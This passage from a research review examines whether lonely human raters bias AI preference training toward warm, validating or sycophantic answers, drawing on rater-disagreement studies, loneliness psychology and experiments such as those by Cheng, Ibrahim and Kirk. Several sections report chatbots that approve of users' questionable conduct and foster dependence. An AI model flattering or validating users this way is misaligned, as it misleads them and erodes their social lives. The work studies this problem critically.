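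Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, was one of the better predictors of loneliness in Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey of companion-chatbot users. If loneliness strongly changed what people recognise as support, *P1SCO* might have found some sign of it through neuroticism. However, a test with two questions per trait is crude, and recognising support in a comment is different from preferring it in an answer.

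| What people judged | Traits measured | Variance explained by traits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | Hu and Collier, 2024 |
| Harmfulness of requests to an AI | Demographics, values, empathy | 2.3% (6.9% with combinations) | Li and colleagues |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | Hu and Collier, 2024 |
| Toxicity of posts on several sites | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | Hu and Collier, 2024 |
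| Their own emotional arousal | Demographics, personality, mood, media habits | 15.2% | Hu and Collier, 2025 |

None of these studies diagnosed mental-health conditions or reported the separate effect of a trait like loneliness. A single trait would usually explain less than the whole set of traits, so a sensible starting guess is that loneliness explains 1 or 2 per cent of the disagreement, and possibly more on emotional topics.

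### Group differences or individual ones

Some researchers conclude from such figures that group differences are real and that standard training averages them away. If 20 per cent of raters find a reply insulting because of experiences they share, a majority vote discards their objection. Other researchers argue that most variation is individual, so knowing a rater's group does little to predict how that person will judge a text.

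In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the individual view. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters gave about 147,000 ratings of intimacy, politeness, offensiveness, sentiment and the safety of AI conversations. They then trained a language model with the same kind of architecture as a reward model to predict each person's ratings. They gave one version only the text, another the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third the text and a number identifying the rater.

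For raters who had appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, but the identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number brought no further gain. For new raters, demographics were almost useless. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the apparent benefit of demographics to people with rare combinations of characteristics. If only one rater in the data is an Asian man in his sixties with a doctorate, his demographics identify him, and the model learns his personal rating habits.

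Orlikowski had reached a similar conclusion in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for its members. But in a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' ID numbers made them worse. Still, the five-dataset result is hard to reconcile with strong demographic effects, at least for the four characteristics tested.

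AI judges may not favour particular groups either. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from three language models with human raters' labels on four tasks. How often a model agreed with a person depended mainly on how much people disagreed about the text, not on the person's demographics.

*PRISM-X* tested how much people prefer a model tailored to their own tastes. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on all of PRISM's ratings pooled, and another that also learned a short code representing each participant's tastes. Two years after the original study, 530 participants came back to compare these with two other models, without knowing which was which. They picked the tailored model's opening reply 31.8 per cent of the time and the pooled model's 28.5 per cent, against 22.0 per cent for a generic model. After longer conversations,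 they rated the tailored model only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one.

Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that participants shared, including one for sycophantic replies. The tailored model may have had too little data to learn from, since PRISM contains only about 45 ratings per person. Some participants instead used a model personalised by demographics, with instructions that described their age, gender and employment. They rated it 52 on average, compared with 65 for the tailored model. Much of that gap was probably due to length, because models with these instructions wrote shorter replies and participants preferred longer ones.

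The two views are compatible. Individual quirks mostly cancel out in a large pool, so even a weak group difference can shift the average, but in a small pool the quirks can matter more. If lonely raters' taste for validation were half a standard deviation stronger than other people's, raising their share of the pool from 17 to 25 per cent would raise the average taste by 0.04 standard deviations. If a company hired 40 people at random, the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT, chance would typically move the average by about 0.16 standard deviations. With 10,000 equally active raters, chance would typically move it by only 0.01, which is less than the effect of the extra lonely raters.

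### Why loneliness might differ from demographics

Loneliness could have a larger effect than age or race because it is more directly related to what the rater is judging. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Two women of 35 may have very different social lives, and their loneliness scores would indicate whether each feels that her relationships fall short. In *PluriHarms*, experience of online toxicity predicted judgments of harm better than race or income did, which fits this argument. Loneliness might be similarly relevant when raters judge responses to a prompt about a friend who has stopped calling.

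The effect could also be smaller, because lonely people may not prefer the same kinds of answers. Some might want comfort and others a practical plan, in which case their preferences would partly cancel out. And because few prompts are personal, even a strong effect on those prompts would be small across a whole dataset.

Paid raters may set their own tastes aside. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) found that crowdworkers' moral identity was related to how accurately they labelled misogynistic tweets, but that for most workers, the financial incentive to give the answers a client expected outweighed their own values. A worker who fears having her work rejected may choose the answer that the guidelines favour, even if she would much rather receive the other one. Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up don't have this incentive.

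Loneliness can also change, unlike most demographic characteristics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish lasting differences between raters from changes within the same rater, which most research on disagreement has neglected. If each person rates everything in one sitting, a mixed model cannot separate the two, so a usually sociable person having a miserable week would look the same as someone who is always miserable.

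### Ratings that may not reflect preferences

All these studies assume that a rating expresses an opinion the rater holds. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this, drawing on survey research from the 1960s. When political scientists asked people the same question months apart, many gave nearly random answers. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, a response known as a non-attitude. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording it can change their answer.

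Both patterns seem to occur in AI data. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had rated both. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs, or 20 per cent. In PluriHarms, where the paired requests were less alike, the figure was 36 per cent. Some of those differences could be reasonable. In one pair, the first request was about how to win the trust of children under 12 and the second was about teenagers aged 14 to 16, and a rater might well think one worse than the other.

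The researchers closely examined 44 of the PRISM cases, all with identical prompts and replies, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They based these labels on their own judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

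Their most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The figure counts verdicts on whole prompts, not individual labels, and comes from simulated panels of five PluriHarms raters. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so filtering out the inconsistent half changed 11 per cent of verdicts. The published figure appears to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Even 11 per cent is probably higher than ordinary data would give, because Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, where a small shift can reverse a majority.

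The more consistent raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency did not look like random error around a common view. Demographics and the psychological traits in PluriHarms barely predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test loneliness, but their result gives no reason to expect lonely raters to be especially unreliable.

*PRISM-X* supports a milder version of the objection. Kirk and colleagues compared the scores that participants gave four models with the rankings they gave the same models in the same session. The scores and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. People's general wishes were steadier. When participants were shown what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent said it still reflected their preferences.

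If many choices are weakly held, a warm tone might easily sway raters who have no settled view of how to answer a stranger's troubles, and perhaps sway lonely raters more easily still. Or these raters might choose almost at random, which would dilute any effect of loneliness in the individual ratings and lower the share of variance that any trait can explain. If half the variance in a set of ratings were momentary noise, a trait that explained 4 per cent of the variance in people's stable preferences would explain only 2 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The small percentages in these studies may therefore understate how far a trait can shift an average over many raters.

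Repeating questions would expose random choices but not consistent differences in how raters interpret a word. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will pass every test of consistency. If lonely raters tended to read the word that way, their ratings would still look perfectly reliable.

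## How loneliness changes the way people judge warmth and support

Psychologists have two ideas about loneliness that lead to opposite predictions for the second link. One is that lonely people crave connection, so a warm answer should please them more than it pleases others. The other is that they are on guard against rejection, so they should distrust a warm answer or enjoy it less. The psychologist John Cacioppo helped develop both ideas, and both could be true of the same person. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with faces, gadgets and human strangers rather than AI answers, so it is only indirect evidence about raters.

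### Hunger for connection

People have a basic drive to form and keep close relationships, which psychologists call the need to belong. When this need goes unmet, loneliness may push people to look for new contacts, much as hunger pushes them to look for food. If so, lonely people should also watch closely for signs of acceptance. *Loneliness and social monitoring* (Floyd and Woo, 2020) reviews several studies that fit this idea. In one, people paid more attention to social information after others had excluded them. In another, people with a strong need for inclusion were better at recognising facial expressions and tones of voice. If this carried over to text, lonely raters would notice kind phrases that other raters skim past.

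Floyd and Woo's own experiment gives this idea little support. They tested 1,035 Mechanical Turk workers, all with the master qualification that Anthropic required of its raters in 2022. Each worker looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described the person's feelings. Lonelier workers did slightly worse on both positive and negative expressions. The correlation was -0.10, so loneliness explained about 1 per cent of the variance, and a worker one standard deviation lonelier than average misread less than one extra photograph. Some workers had first read that the test predicted social or academic success. Among the 332 who had not, the correlation was -0.08 and not statistically significant. Lonely people may look harder for social cues without reading them any better.

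Lonely raters might also value an AI's warm answers more because they more readily see a mind behind them. Psychologists call attributing human qualities to non-human things anthropomorphism. Three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) linked it to loneliness. Chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. People who were made to feel lonely anthropomorphised pets more and believed more strongly in supernatural beings such as God. A further comparison suggested that unpleasant moods in general did not have this effect.

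Later studies have produced conflicting results. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz and colleagues, 2016) found the same association in a larger sample of 178 people, and found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. But *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) found little or no sign of the link among 885 Mechanical Turk workers. Reviewers had approved the study's plan before data collection began, so the researchers could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. A sample of that size would detect a correlation of 0.1 about 85 per cent of the time. *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024) calls the result a non-replication. The replication tested only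 the correlation with chronic loneliness and did not repeat the experiments that induced loneliness.

The replication also has weaknesses, which the researchers discuss in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*. Many answers were at the bottom of the scale, and measures meant to capture anthropomorphism correlated poorly with one another. The replication also used the original gadgets from 2008. If nearly everyone denies that an alarm clock has intentions, the scale cannot separate lonely people from the rest. People could disagree more about whether a chatbot has intentions when it writes fluently about a user's feelings.

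Lonely people may be less likely than others to see machines as human, even when the machines are more humanlike. Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see robots as human. On balance, anthropomorphism is a weak basis for expecting lonely raters to favour warm answers.

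### Wariness of rejection

Cacioppo and Hawkley (2009) give the best-known version of the opposite view in *Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition*. Isolation is dangerous for a social animal, so a person who feels isolated becomes watchful for social threats. They may read a friend's neutral comment as an attack and answer a friendly joke defensively. The friend then draws back, which deepens the loneliness. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* points out that lonely people still want company, but they expect less good to come of it and try harder to avoid rejection.

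Evidence for the watchfulness itself is mixed. In *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* (2025), Restrepo, Silver and colleagues looked for it in four datasets with 414 participants. Participants had to identify the ink colour of words as fast as they could. If a word about rejection grabs a lonely person's attention, identifying its colour should take them longer. Lonely participants were no slower than others on such words. The task could detect interference in general, because in the three datasets that included this check, participants took about 107 milliseconds longer when a colour word appeared in ink of a different colour.

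Other methods have given more support. Restrepo and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which lonely adults looked sooner at socially threatening images, and an experiment in which a negative tone of voice slowed lonely listeners' responses. Raters usually read text, so the result for written words is more relevant to them. But colour naming measures interference over fractions of a second, while a rater can spend minutes deciding whether "you could have told her sooner" is helpful or hurtful. Lonely people might interpret such a sentence more harshly even if they don't notice it any faster.

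The evidence on trust is stronger, though it concerns trust in people. Lieberz, Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2021), in *Loneliness and the Social Brain*, screened 3,678 adults and selected 42 with high loneliness scores and 40 with low ones. The lonely group reported much less trust in other people, by 1.02 standard deviations, and preferred to stand about 10 centimetres farther from a stranger. Because the study compared people near opposite ends of the scale, it exaggerates the gap between ordinary raters. Lonely participants also risked less money in an investment game, but they were equally cautious in a game of chance with no partner to trust, so some of their caution may have had nothing to do with people.

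Lieberz and colleagues also had each participant hold a friendly conversation with a stranger who worked for the researchers. Afterwards, positive mood rose by about 3.5 points among the less lonely participants but by only about 1 point among the lonely ones, too little to distinguish from no change. Yet both groups rated the conversation equally pleasant, averaging 82 out of 100 overall. A lonely rater could therefore get less comfort from a warm answer and still rate it as highly as other raters would. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference in pleasantness of less than about 10 points.

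Distrust may also take time to develop. In *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* (Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues, 2025), 54 people, 29 of them with a psychotic disorder, played 20-round investment games. In each round, a participant chose how much of £10 to share with a partner. The game tripled that amount, and the partner returned some of it. Participants believed the partners were people, but a computer program decided the repayments. Lonelier participants trusted generous partners less and reacted more strongly to changes in a partner's generosity. The pattern held in participants with and without psychosis.

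Bellucci and colleagues also cite studies of single, anonymous encounters in which lonely people trusted new partners more than other people did. A paid rater who compares answers from unnamed models is in a similar position, while someone who has used the same assistant for months is more like a player in the 20-round game. If these findings carry over to AI, wariness should affect a long-term user's feedback more than a paid rater's comparisons.

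### How lonely people judge chatbots

Lonely people's ratings of a chatbot's answers don't measure whether it relieves their loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment that researchers in the economics network CESifo ran with 12,365 French adults. Half of the participants had personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days, and the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group rated their conversations as more pleasant on average than the other group did, but became lonelier by comparison. If the developer had collected those pleasantness scores as feedback, the chatbots would have looked successful.

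Epley, whose work linked loneliness to anthropomorphism, commented that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known. If so, lonely users may recognise that something is missing from a comforting answer, but they might still choose it over the alternative.

A smaller experiment found a similar difference between expressing empathy and relieving loneliness. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. An analysis of the messages found that Sam had expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students' negative moods also eased just after they texted Sam. Most participants were rarely lonely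 to begin with, so we can learn little from their reactions about how lonely people would respond.

To find out whether lonely people rate chatbots differently, researchers would have to compare the scores that lonely and less lonely people give to the same replies. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, run by MIT and OpenAI, comes close to this comparison. Its 981 participants filled in a loneliness questionnaire at the start. Their scores averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. At the end, they reported how much they trusted ChatGPT, whether they saw it as a friend, and how much empathy they perceived in it.

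Fang and colleagues used these perceptions to predict participants' final outcomes, adjusting for their starting levels. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end (coefficient 0.13). People who felt that it recognised and cared about their negative emotions socialised slightly more with other people (0.05), and those who felt that it shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it (0.04). Those who resonated with emotions they saw in the chatbot were a little less lonely at the end (-0.06).

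These coefficients are adjusted for initial loneliness, so they compare people who began equally lonely and then perceived the chatbot differently. They are not evidence about lonely raters, because testing the second link requires comparing people who began with different levels of loneliness. A sample of 981 could detect a correlation as small as about 0.09 between loneliness at the start and perceived empathy at the end.

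Fang and colleagues tested whether the type of conversation affected people differently depending on their condition at the start, but these moderation tests also measured effects on users' lives rather than on their ratings. Personal conversations reduced emotional dependence more among those who were already more dependent, and reduced socialising among those who already socialised little. These results come from a version of the paper that also reported small effects of topic and voice on loneliness. In the version titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, those effects on loneliness were not significant.

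Companion-chatbot users offer some clues about what lonely people like in an answer. Of the 404 users Liu and colleagues surveyed, only 12 per cent had first sought companionship, compared with 31 per cent who wanted to explore the technology and 26 per cent who wanted entertainment. Some described the chatbot as a safe place to express themselves. One wrote of feeling lonely, wanting to be left alone, and talking to an AI companion because it would not judge. At least as much as affection, this user valued freedom from criticism, which a wary person could also want.

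### Other unusual social baselines

Research on attachment (how people relate to those closest to them) suggests that lonely raters may have opposing preferences. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and seek closeness intensely, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness. In *Experiences in close relationships, interpersonal trust and OXTR expression*, both traits independently predicted greater loneliness (coefficients of 0.17 for anxiety and 0.22 for avoidance). Lower trust also predicted it. If anxious raters chose the affectionate answer and avoidant raters chose the reserved one, their preferences would partly cancel out.

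There is little direct evidence about attachment and AI. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who used ChatGPT regularly, all of them in romantic relationships. Three described themselves as securely attached, three as avoidant and one as a mixture of the two. Students of every type valued being able to talk without judgment, and avoidant students used ChatGPT partly so they didn't have to be vulnerable with another person. None of the students was anxiously attached, though anxiously attached people would seem the most likely to crave reassurance.

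Social anxiety often accompanies loneliness, and a socially anxious rater might be especially sensitive to disapproval in an answer. Autistic raters' judgments are harder to predict. Floyd and Woo used a photograph test from autism research, but recognising feelings from people's eyes is a different skill from judging the tone of a written reply.

Loneliness also varies by country. *Lonely societies* reports that in the formerly totalitarian countries of Eastern and Central Europe, 23 per cent of older people were lonely, against 10 per cent elsewhere in Europe, and trust in other people was also lower. A developer who recruits raters in several countries may therefore mix differences in loneliness with differences in trust, and perhaps with differences in local customs about how openly to offer support.

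### When each prediction should hold

The two predictions conflict less than they first appear to. A comparison can involve both how warm the answers are and how much they criticise the user. Suppose that a rater's reward for an answer rises with its warmth $W$ and falls with its criticism $C$:

$$r_A - r_B = w\,(W_A - W_B) - c\,(C_A - C_B)$$

The weight $w$ is how much the rater values warmth, and $c$ is how much the rater dislikes criticism. Hunger for connection should raise $w$. Wariness should lower $w$ because the rater doubts that the warmth is sincere, and raise $c$ because criticism feels like rejection.

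For illustration, let a typical rater have weights of 1 for both. Let a hungry rater have 1.5 for warmth and 1 for criticism, and a wary rater 0.7 for warmth and 1.5 for criticism. If answers differ by one unit wherever they differ, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these chances that the rater picks answer A:

| Answer A | Answer B | Typical | Hungry | Wary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, no criticism | Cool, no criticism | 73% | 82% | 67% |
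| Uncritical | Critical, equally warm | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| Warm and uncritical | Cool and critical | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Cool and uncritical | Warm and critical | 50% | 38% | 69% |

The weights are invented, so only the direction of the differences matters. When one answer in a pair is both warmer and less critical, hungry and wary raters both favour it more than a typical rater does. A researcher using a dataset full of such pairs could tell that lonely raters liked comforting answers, but not why. The reason matters for the trained model because hungry raters would reward it for correcting users kindly, while wary raters would reward it for not correcting them at all.

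The evidence for a higher $w$ is weak, since the largest test of the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism found almost no link. Lieberz and colleagues found that lonely participants rated a friendly conversation as highly as others did, which is some reason to think that $w$ is about the same for everyone. A higher $c$ fits the theory of wariness and the companion user's remark about judgment, but nobody has established it for AI answers. It also would not appear if wary raters suspected that agreement was flattery, just as they might suspect warmth.

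Either effect should be strongest when an answer concerns the rater's own life. A user who asks whether a friend is avoiding him could be comforted by reassurance or hurt by criticism. A paid worker who reads the same exchange has no relationship at stake, though she may still identify with the user if she has lost a friend.

A rater's recent company could also affect their judgment. If the finding by Bartz and colleagues holds for chatbots, a lonely person who has just thought about a close friend should see the AI as less like a person, and might be less moved by its kindness.

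Both predictions mostly don't apply to factual prompts. Two correct explanations of how to convert cups of flour to grams differ little in warmth and contain no criticism of the user, so lonely and sociable raters should mostly choose the same one. The exception is a question in which the user has already stated a wrong answer. Correcting it is mild criticism, and a wary rater might mark the correction down even on a minor topic.

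## Experiments on who prefers validating and warm AI answers

Three research teams have recently asked people to rate or choose between AI systems that differed in how validating or warm they were. On average, participants in all three projects preferred more validation or warmth. None of the teams has reported whether lonely participants preferred it more strongly, as the second link requires. One team checked whether people with weaker social ties reacted differently and found no sign that they did.

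### Average preferences and differences between people

Suppose that people of average loneliness rate validating answers $a$ points higher than less validating ones, and that this preference grows by $m$ points for each standard deviation of loneliness. If raters are $g$ standard deviations lonelier than the public, then

$$\text{raters' average preference} = a + m g$$

Training on the average preference $a$ would teach a model to validate its users regardless of who rated the answers. The loneliness hypothesis adds the moderator effect $m$, whose contribution is proportional to $g$. The surveys of crowdworkers suggested values of $g$ between 0 and 0.62.

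A null result, meaning no statistically significant moderator effect, is compatible with a range of values of $m$ that can be wide, so it does not show that $m$ is zero. In a balanced experiment, estimates of $m$ and $a$ are about equally uncertain, so researchers who recruit just enough people to detect an average preference will often miss a moderator effect unless it is about as large as the average preference.

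### Approval and criticism in personal conflicts

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). In two of them, participants imagined having written a Reddit post about a personal conflict. In one post, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong. Participants read an answer that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it.

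In the third experiment, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants rated the approving answers 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the source of those answers more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. The smallest difference in quality came from the live conversations and equals about a third of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen participant who had talked to the approving chatbot would have about a 59 per cent chance of giving a higher score than one who had talked to the critical chatbot. That is close to the 60-to-40 split in the earlier example of the gentle and brisk answers,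 although each participant here saw only one version and did not compare the two.

Both chatbots in the live experiment had instructions to be polite and empathetic, so the difference probably came from their verdicts rather than their tone. The difference could still reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for validation, because no group talked to a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain this omission by saying that people often took answers meant to be neutral as implicit approval.

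One of the Reddit experiments also varied the tone. Half the answers were in a neutral, machine-like style and half in the style of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". The October 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that in the machine-like style, approval raised participants' belief in the AI's honesty and goodwill by 0.61 points. In the friendly style, participants trusted the AI about as much when it criticized as when it approved. The advantage of approval in quality ratings also shrank, from 0.64 points in the machine-like style to 0.22 in the friendly one, but that change could be due to chance.

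In the simple model of hungry and wary raters, the rewards for warmth and for a lack of criticism add up. In this experiment, the two partly substituted for each other, at least in their effect on trust. If the same is true of lonely raters, a friendly tone might lead some of them to accept a correction they would otherwise mark down.

### Personality and other traits as moderators

Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, use of AI and Big Five personality traits. Some of these predicted how generously people scored. In the live experiment, for example, more agreeable participants gave higher quality ratings to both chatbots. Scoring all answers higher would not change which one a rater picks in a comparison.

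The relevant test is whether a trait changed the gap between ratings of the approving and critical versions. No trait significantly changed this gap for quality, trust or intention to return in any of the three experiments, after Cheng and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI.

The correction is important because testing many traits produces false positives. The statistics in the preprint, which covers two of the experiments, imply 21 or 22 tests for each outcome. Across the four ratings of the AI in both experiments, chance alone would produce eight or nine results below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The experiments produced seven, which involved age, gender, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but not neuroticism or extraversion, the two personality traits most closely related to loneliness.

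This is mild evidence against the second link, as are the weak personality results in *P1SCO*. But Cheng and colleagues used a personality test as short as the one in *P1SCO*, and they did not measure loneliness.

The gender result shows that such an analysis can miss a large difference. In the live experiment, approval raised participants' intention to return by 0.61 points overall, but the estimated effect was 0.58 points smaller for men than for women. Given the sample's mix of men and women, that corresponds to about 0.87 points for women and 0.29 for men. The researchers couldn't distinguish this difference from chance after correction, although a threefold difference would matter a great deal to a developer whose raters were mostly women.

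The live experiment may also have excluded some of the people most relevant to the hypothesis. Of 1,713 recruits, the researchers turned away 881 who had not experienced anything "very similar" to one of four example conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. People with few friends and little family contact have fewer occasions for such conflicts, so they were probably less likely to pass the screening, though lonely people with busy social lives could have passed it easily.

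### A choice between three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the loneliness hypothesis. It reports five experiments with 3,075 Americans and includes the neutral chatbot that Cheng and colleagues lacked. A sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with users and supported their views, while a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. Language models tend to validate users by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove any leftover validation from the neutral version's answers. Some experiments also included a challenging version, which questioned users' views. All versions had the same instructions about tone.

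In the experiment closest to preference training, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They then had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent. The published test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by 25 and 20 per cent, but it doesn't show which version had the larger share.

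The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options can convert these shares into rewards. It makes the chance of choosing each option proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the option's reward. The sycophantic version's reward is then 0.78 higher than the runner-up's, since 0.78 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their votes, 273/125. The model predicts that people would pick the sycophantic version over the runner-up 69 per cent of the time in a direct comparison.

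Lonely participants alone are unlikely to have produced this result. Even if a quarter of the 500 participants had been lonely and all of them had chosen the sycophantic version, 39 per cent of the rest would still have chosen it, more than chose either alternative. One of the alternatives could have been the favourite among the other participants only if more than 30 per cent of the sample had been lonely and all of them had chosen the sycophantic version.

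People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than others to explain their choice by saying that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often cited its objectivity. The sycophantic version might therefore have a smaller lead if raters had to pick the answer with the most useful advice instead of the chatbot they wanted to keep talking to.

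Another experiment suggests that people don't expect this preference in themselves. Participants said they wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet in a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on those two kinds of support, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, and rated the two versions about equally for information. Asking raters in advance whether they want validation from an AI may therefore poorly predict which answers they will choose.

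### People with weaker social ties

Ibrahim and colleagues examined social ties in their longest experiment, in which 1,364 people either talked to one version of the chatbot for three weeks or were in a comparison group without a chatbot. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Every week, they reported how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. Users of the sycophantic version still preferred to seek advice from people, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of users of the neutral version.

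The researchers had planned in advance to test whether effects like this were larger for some participants than others. The strength of a person's social network made no significant difference to the shift towards AI advice or to the other three main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. If sycophantic AI appealed mainly to people who lacked company, participants with weak networks should have shifted towards it more than the rest. Agreeableness and earlier trust in AI advice also made no significant difference.

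This counts against the hypothesis more directly than the personality results do, but network strength reflects social isolation more than loneliness, so some of the well-connected participants may have been lonely.

The weekly question also asked participants to compare the chatbot with friends and family, rather than to choose between answers, so their responses depend on how good their friends are as well as how much they like validation. A lonely participant might already have been unwilling to ask her family for advice in the first week, leaving less room for the chatbot to change her preference. Ibrahim and colleagues report no moderator tests for the three-way choice.

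Participants with the sycophantic version also became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers' explanation is that getting easy understanding from an AI makes people expect more from human company. Higher expectations could make people lonelier even if they see others just as often. If so, some lonely users who reward validating answers may be lonely partly because of earlier validating answers. A survey linking loneliness to a preference for validation could not show which came first.

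### Doses of warmth over four weeks

The experiments so far mainly varied what the AI said about the user's views. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) mainly varied how much the AI behaved like a friend. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Kirk's team made one from examples of friendly and distant replies, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to create five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The friendliest version joked and expressed emotion and interest in the user, while the most distant was cold and formal.

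The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant was to talk to one version of the AI every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about government policy. After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was.

On average, participants rated the two friendly versions 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the two distant ones, but not significantly more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points). The moderately friendly version was the most popular, and ratings fell for the friendliest one. This resembles the curve that Yu and Rau found for validation. Lonely raters might prefer a friendlier version than other people do, or they might prefer the same version more strongly. Loneliness would be a moderator in both cases, but only the first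 would push a model towards excessive warmth.

The contrast between likeability and helpfulness suggests that a friendly tone may influence raters less when a company asks which answer is more helpful than when it asks which one they like. Approval seems harder to separate from perceived quality, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated approving answers as higher in quality. Tone and approval are not fully separated here, however, because Kirk and colleagues found that stronger doses of friendliness also made the model more sycophantic on a standard test.

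In the first conversation, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Participants had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the distant ones more engaging. Preference training usually relies on judgments of short interactions, so it may overestimate how much people will like a friendly assistant after a month, which is one argument for collecting some ratings later. Paid raters who read hundreds of friendly answers a week might also tire of them. If the busiest raters are also the loneliest, this fatigue could offset part of any extra liking they have for warmth. But the comparison is uncertain because participants talked to the same version each day, while raters see short samples from many models.

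Validation may keep its appeal longer than friendliness. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. In the British experiment, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper for the friendlier versions. The experiments used different models, questions and countries, which could explain the contrast.

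Participants grew sadder each week about the end of their conversations, particularly with the friendlier versions, even as they found those versions less engaging. About 23 per cent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. For these people, scores after each conversation and counts of return visits would give a developer opposite signals. Lonely users might plausibly feel sadder than others about losing the chatbot, and a thumbs-up button would not measure that sadness.

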